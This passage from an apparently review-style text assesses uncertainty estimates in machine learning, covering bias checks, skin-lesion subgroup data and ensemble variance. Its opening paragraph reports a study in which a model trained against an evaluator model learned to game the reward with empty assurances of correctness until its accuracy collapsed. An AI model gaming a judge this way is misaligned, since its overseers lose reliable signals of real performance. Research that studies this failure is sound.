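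Using models from different developers did not solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics by rewarding answers that an evaluator model judged correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical one. Averaging the judgments of four evaluators from four developers made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Giving the evaluator the true answer on just 1% of the problems largely prevented it. This is good evidence that a little outside information can correct a shared error better than several extra evaluators can, though it comes from one small model and one kind of task.

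### Three recommendations

For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking bias separately, treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty, and combining several methods. The evidence is strongest for checking bias separately.

They suggest checking bias with held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out data measure the error of the model in use, which combines bias with random variation from its training run, but users care about this combined error. If predictions for one hospital are 2 too low and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average error over 25 patients will be about 2, with a standard error of 0.1. An average over all hospitals could hide this error, so users need to check each important group separately.

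Some groups have too little data to establish how well a model performs on them. The skin-lesion test set had no malignant images for the darkest of six skin types and only three to six for each of the next two. Even if a classifier recognised all six malignant images, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it detects more than 61% of such lesions. To conclude that it detects more than 95%, we would need 59 malignant images without a miss. Koole and colleagues attribute the lower entropy on darker skin to the near absence of malignant cases, not to better performance.

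The lower-bound reading is less reliable. Jiménez and colleagues write that the estimates of all the methods they tested fall systematically below the reference distribution's variance, but their own averages include several exceptions:

| Data | Reference variance | Average epistemic estimates above it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated curve, 100 points | 0.041 | Variational Bayes 0.079, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo 2.131, Laplace 4.211 |
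| Simulated curve, 500 points | 0.013 | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo 0.378, Laplace 0.487 |
| Taxi trips | 0.0129 | Laplace 0.0137, Gaussian process 0.0636, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo 0.1148 |

An estimate above the reference variance could still be a lower bound on reducible error if the method's bias is large enough. That might be true of variational Bayes, but it is implausible for the estimates of 2.1 and 4.2. The simulated curve stays between −1 and 1, so even a model that always predicted zero would have a squared error of at most 1.

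The spread of the members' predictions is a lower bound only on the members' average squared error, but users act on the averaged prediction. This matters for deep ensembles too. On the taxi data, the procedural variance was 0.0096 and the data variance was 0.0033. Averaging ten networks would cut the procedural variance to a tenth and leave the data variance unchanged, for a total of about 0.0043. The deep ensemble's epistemic estimate was 0.0083, so it is a lower bound on the average's reducible error only if the squared bias is at least 0.004. At a single input, the spread can also be too high by chance. If the members' predictions follow a normal distribution, the spread of five networks will exceed the true procedural variance about 29% of the time.

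A weaker rule holds despite these objections. No epistemic estimate, however low, is enough reason to skip other checks. A high estimate is a reason to look more closely, as long as the method does not give high estimates almost everywhere.

Combining methods helps if they miss different errors. But in the skin-lesion study, the rank correlations between the five methods' entropies ranged from 0.54 to 0.91, and all the methods tended to be overconfident on the errors they shared. Jiménez and colleagues give no rule for combining estimates that conflict. On their simulated curve with 100 points, the average epistemic estimates range from 0.003 to 4.2. A user who referred every case where any method's estimate exceeded 0.05 would probably refer nearly all of them. A better combination would add a different kind of evidence, such as another sensor, a measure of distance from the training data,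 or recent outcomes.

In the ICML abstract, Jiménez and colleagues add that these estimates are fit for high-stakes decisions only if users fully understand their limits and developers acknowledge them. The clinicians missed more conditions when the AI withheld a prediction, which suggests that a general warning would not be enough. Developers could instead publish the error rate for cases that their rule does not refer to a human, broken down by hospital, patient group or weather condition, with the number of cases used to calculate each rate.
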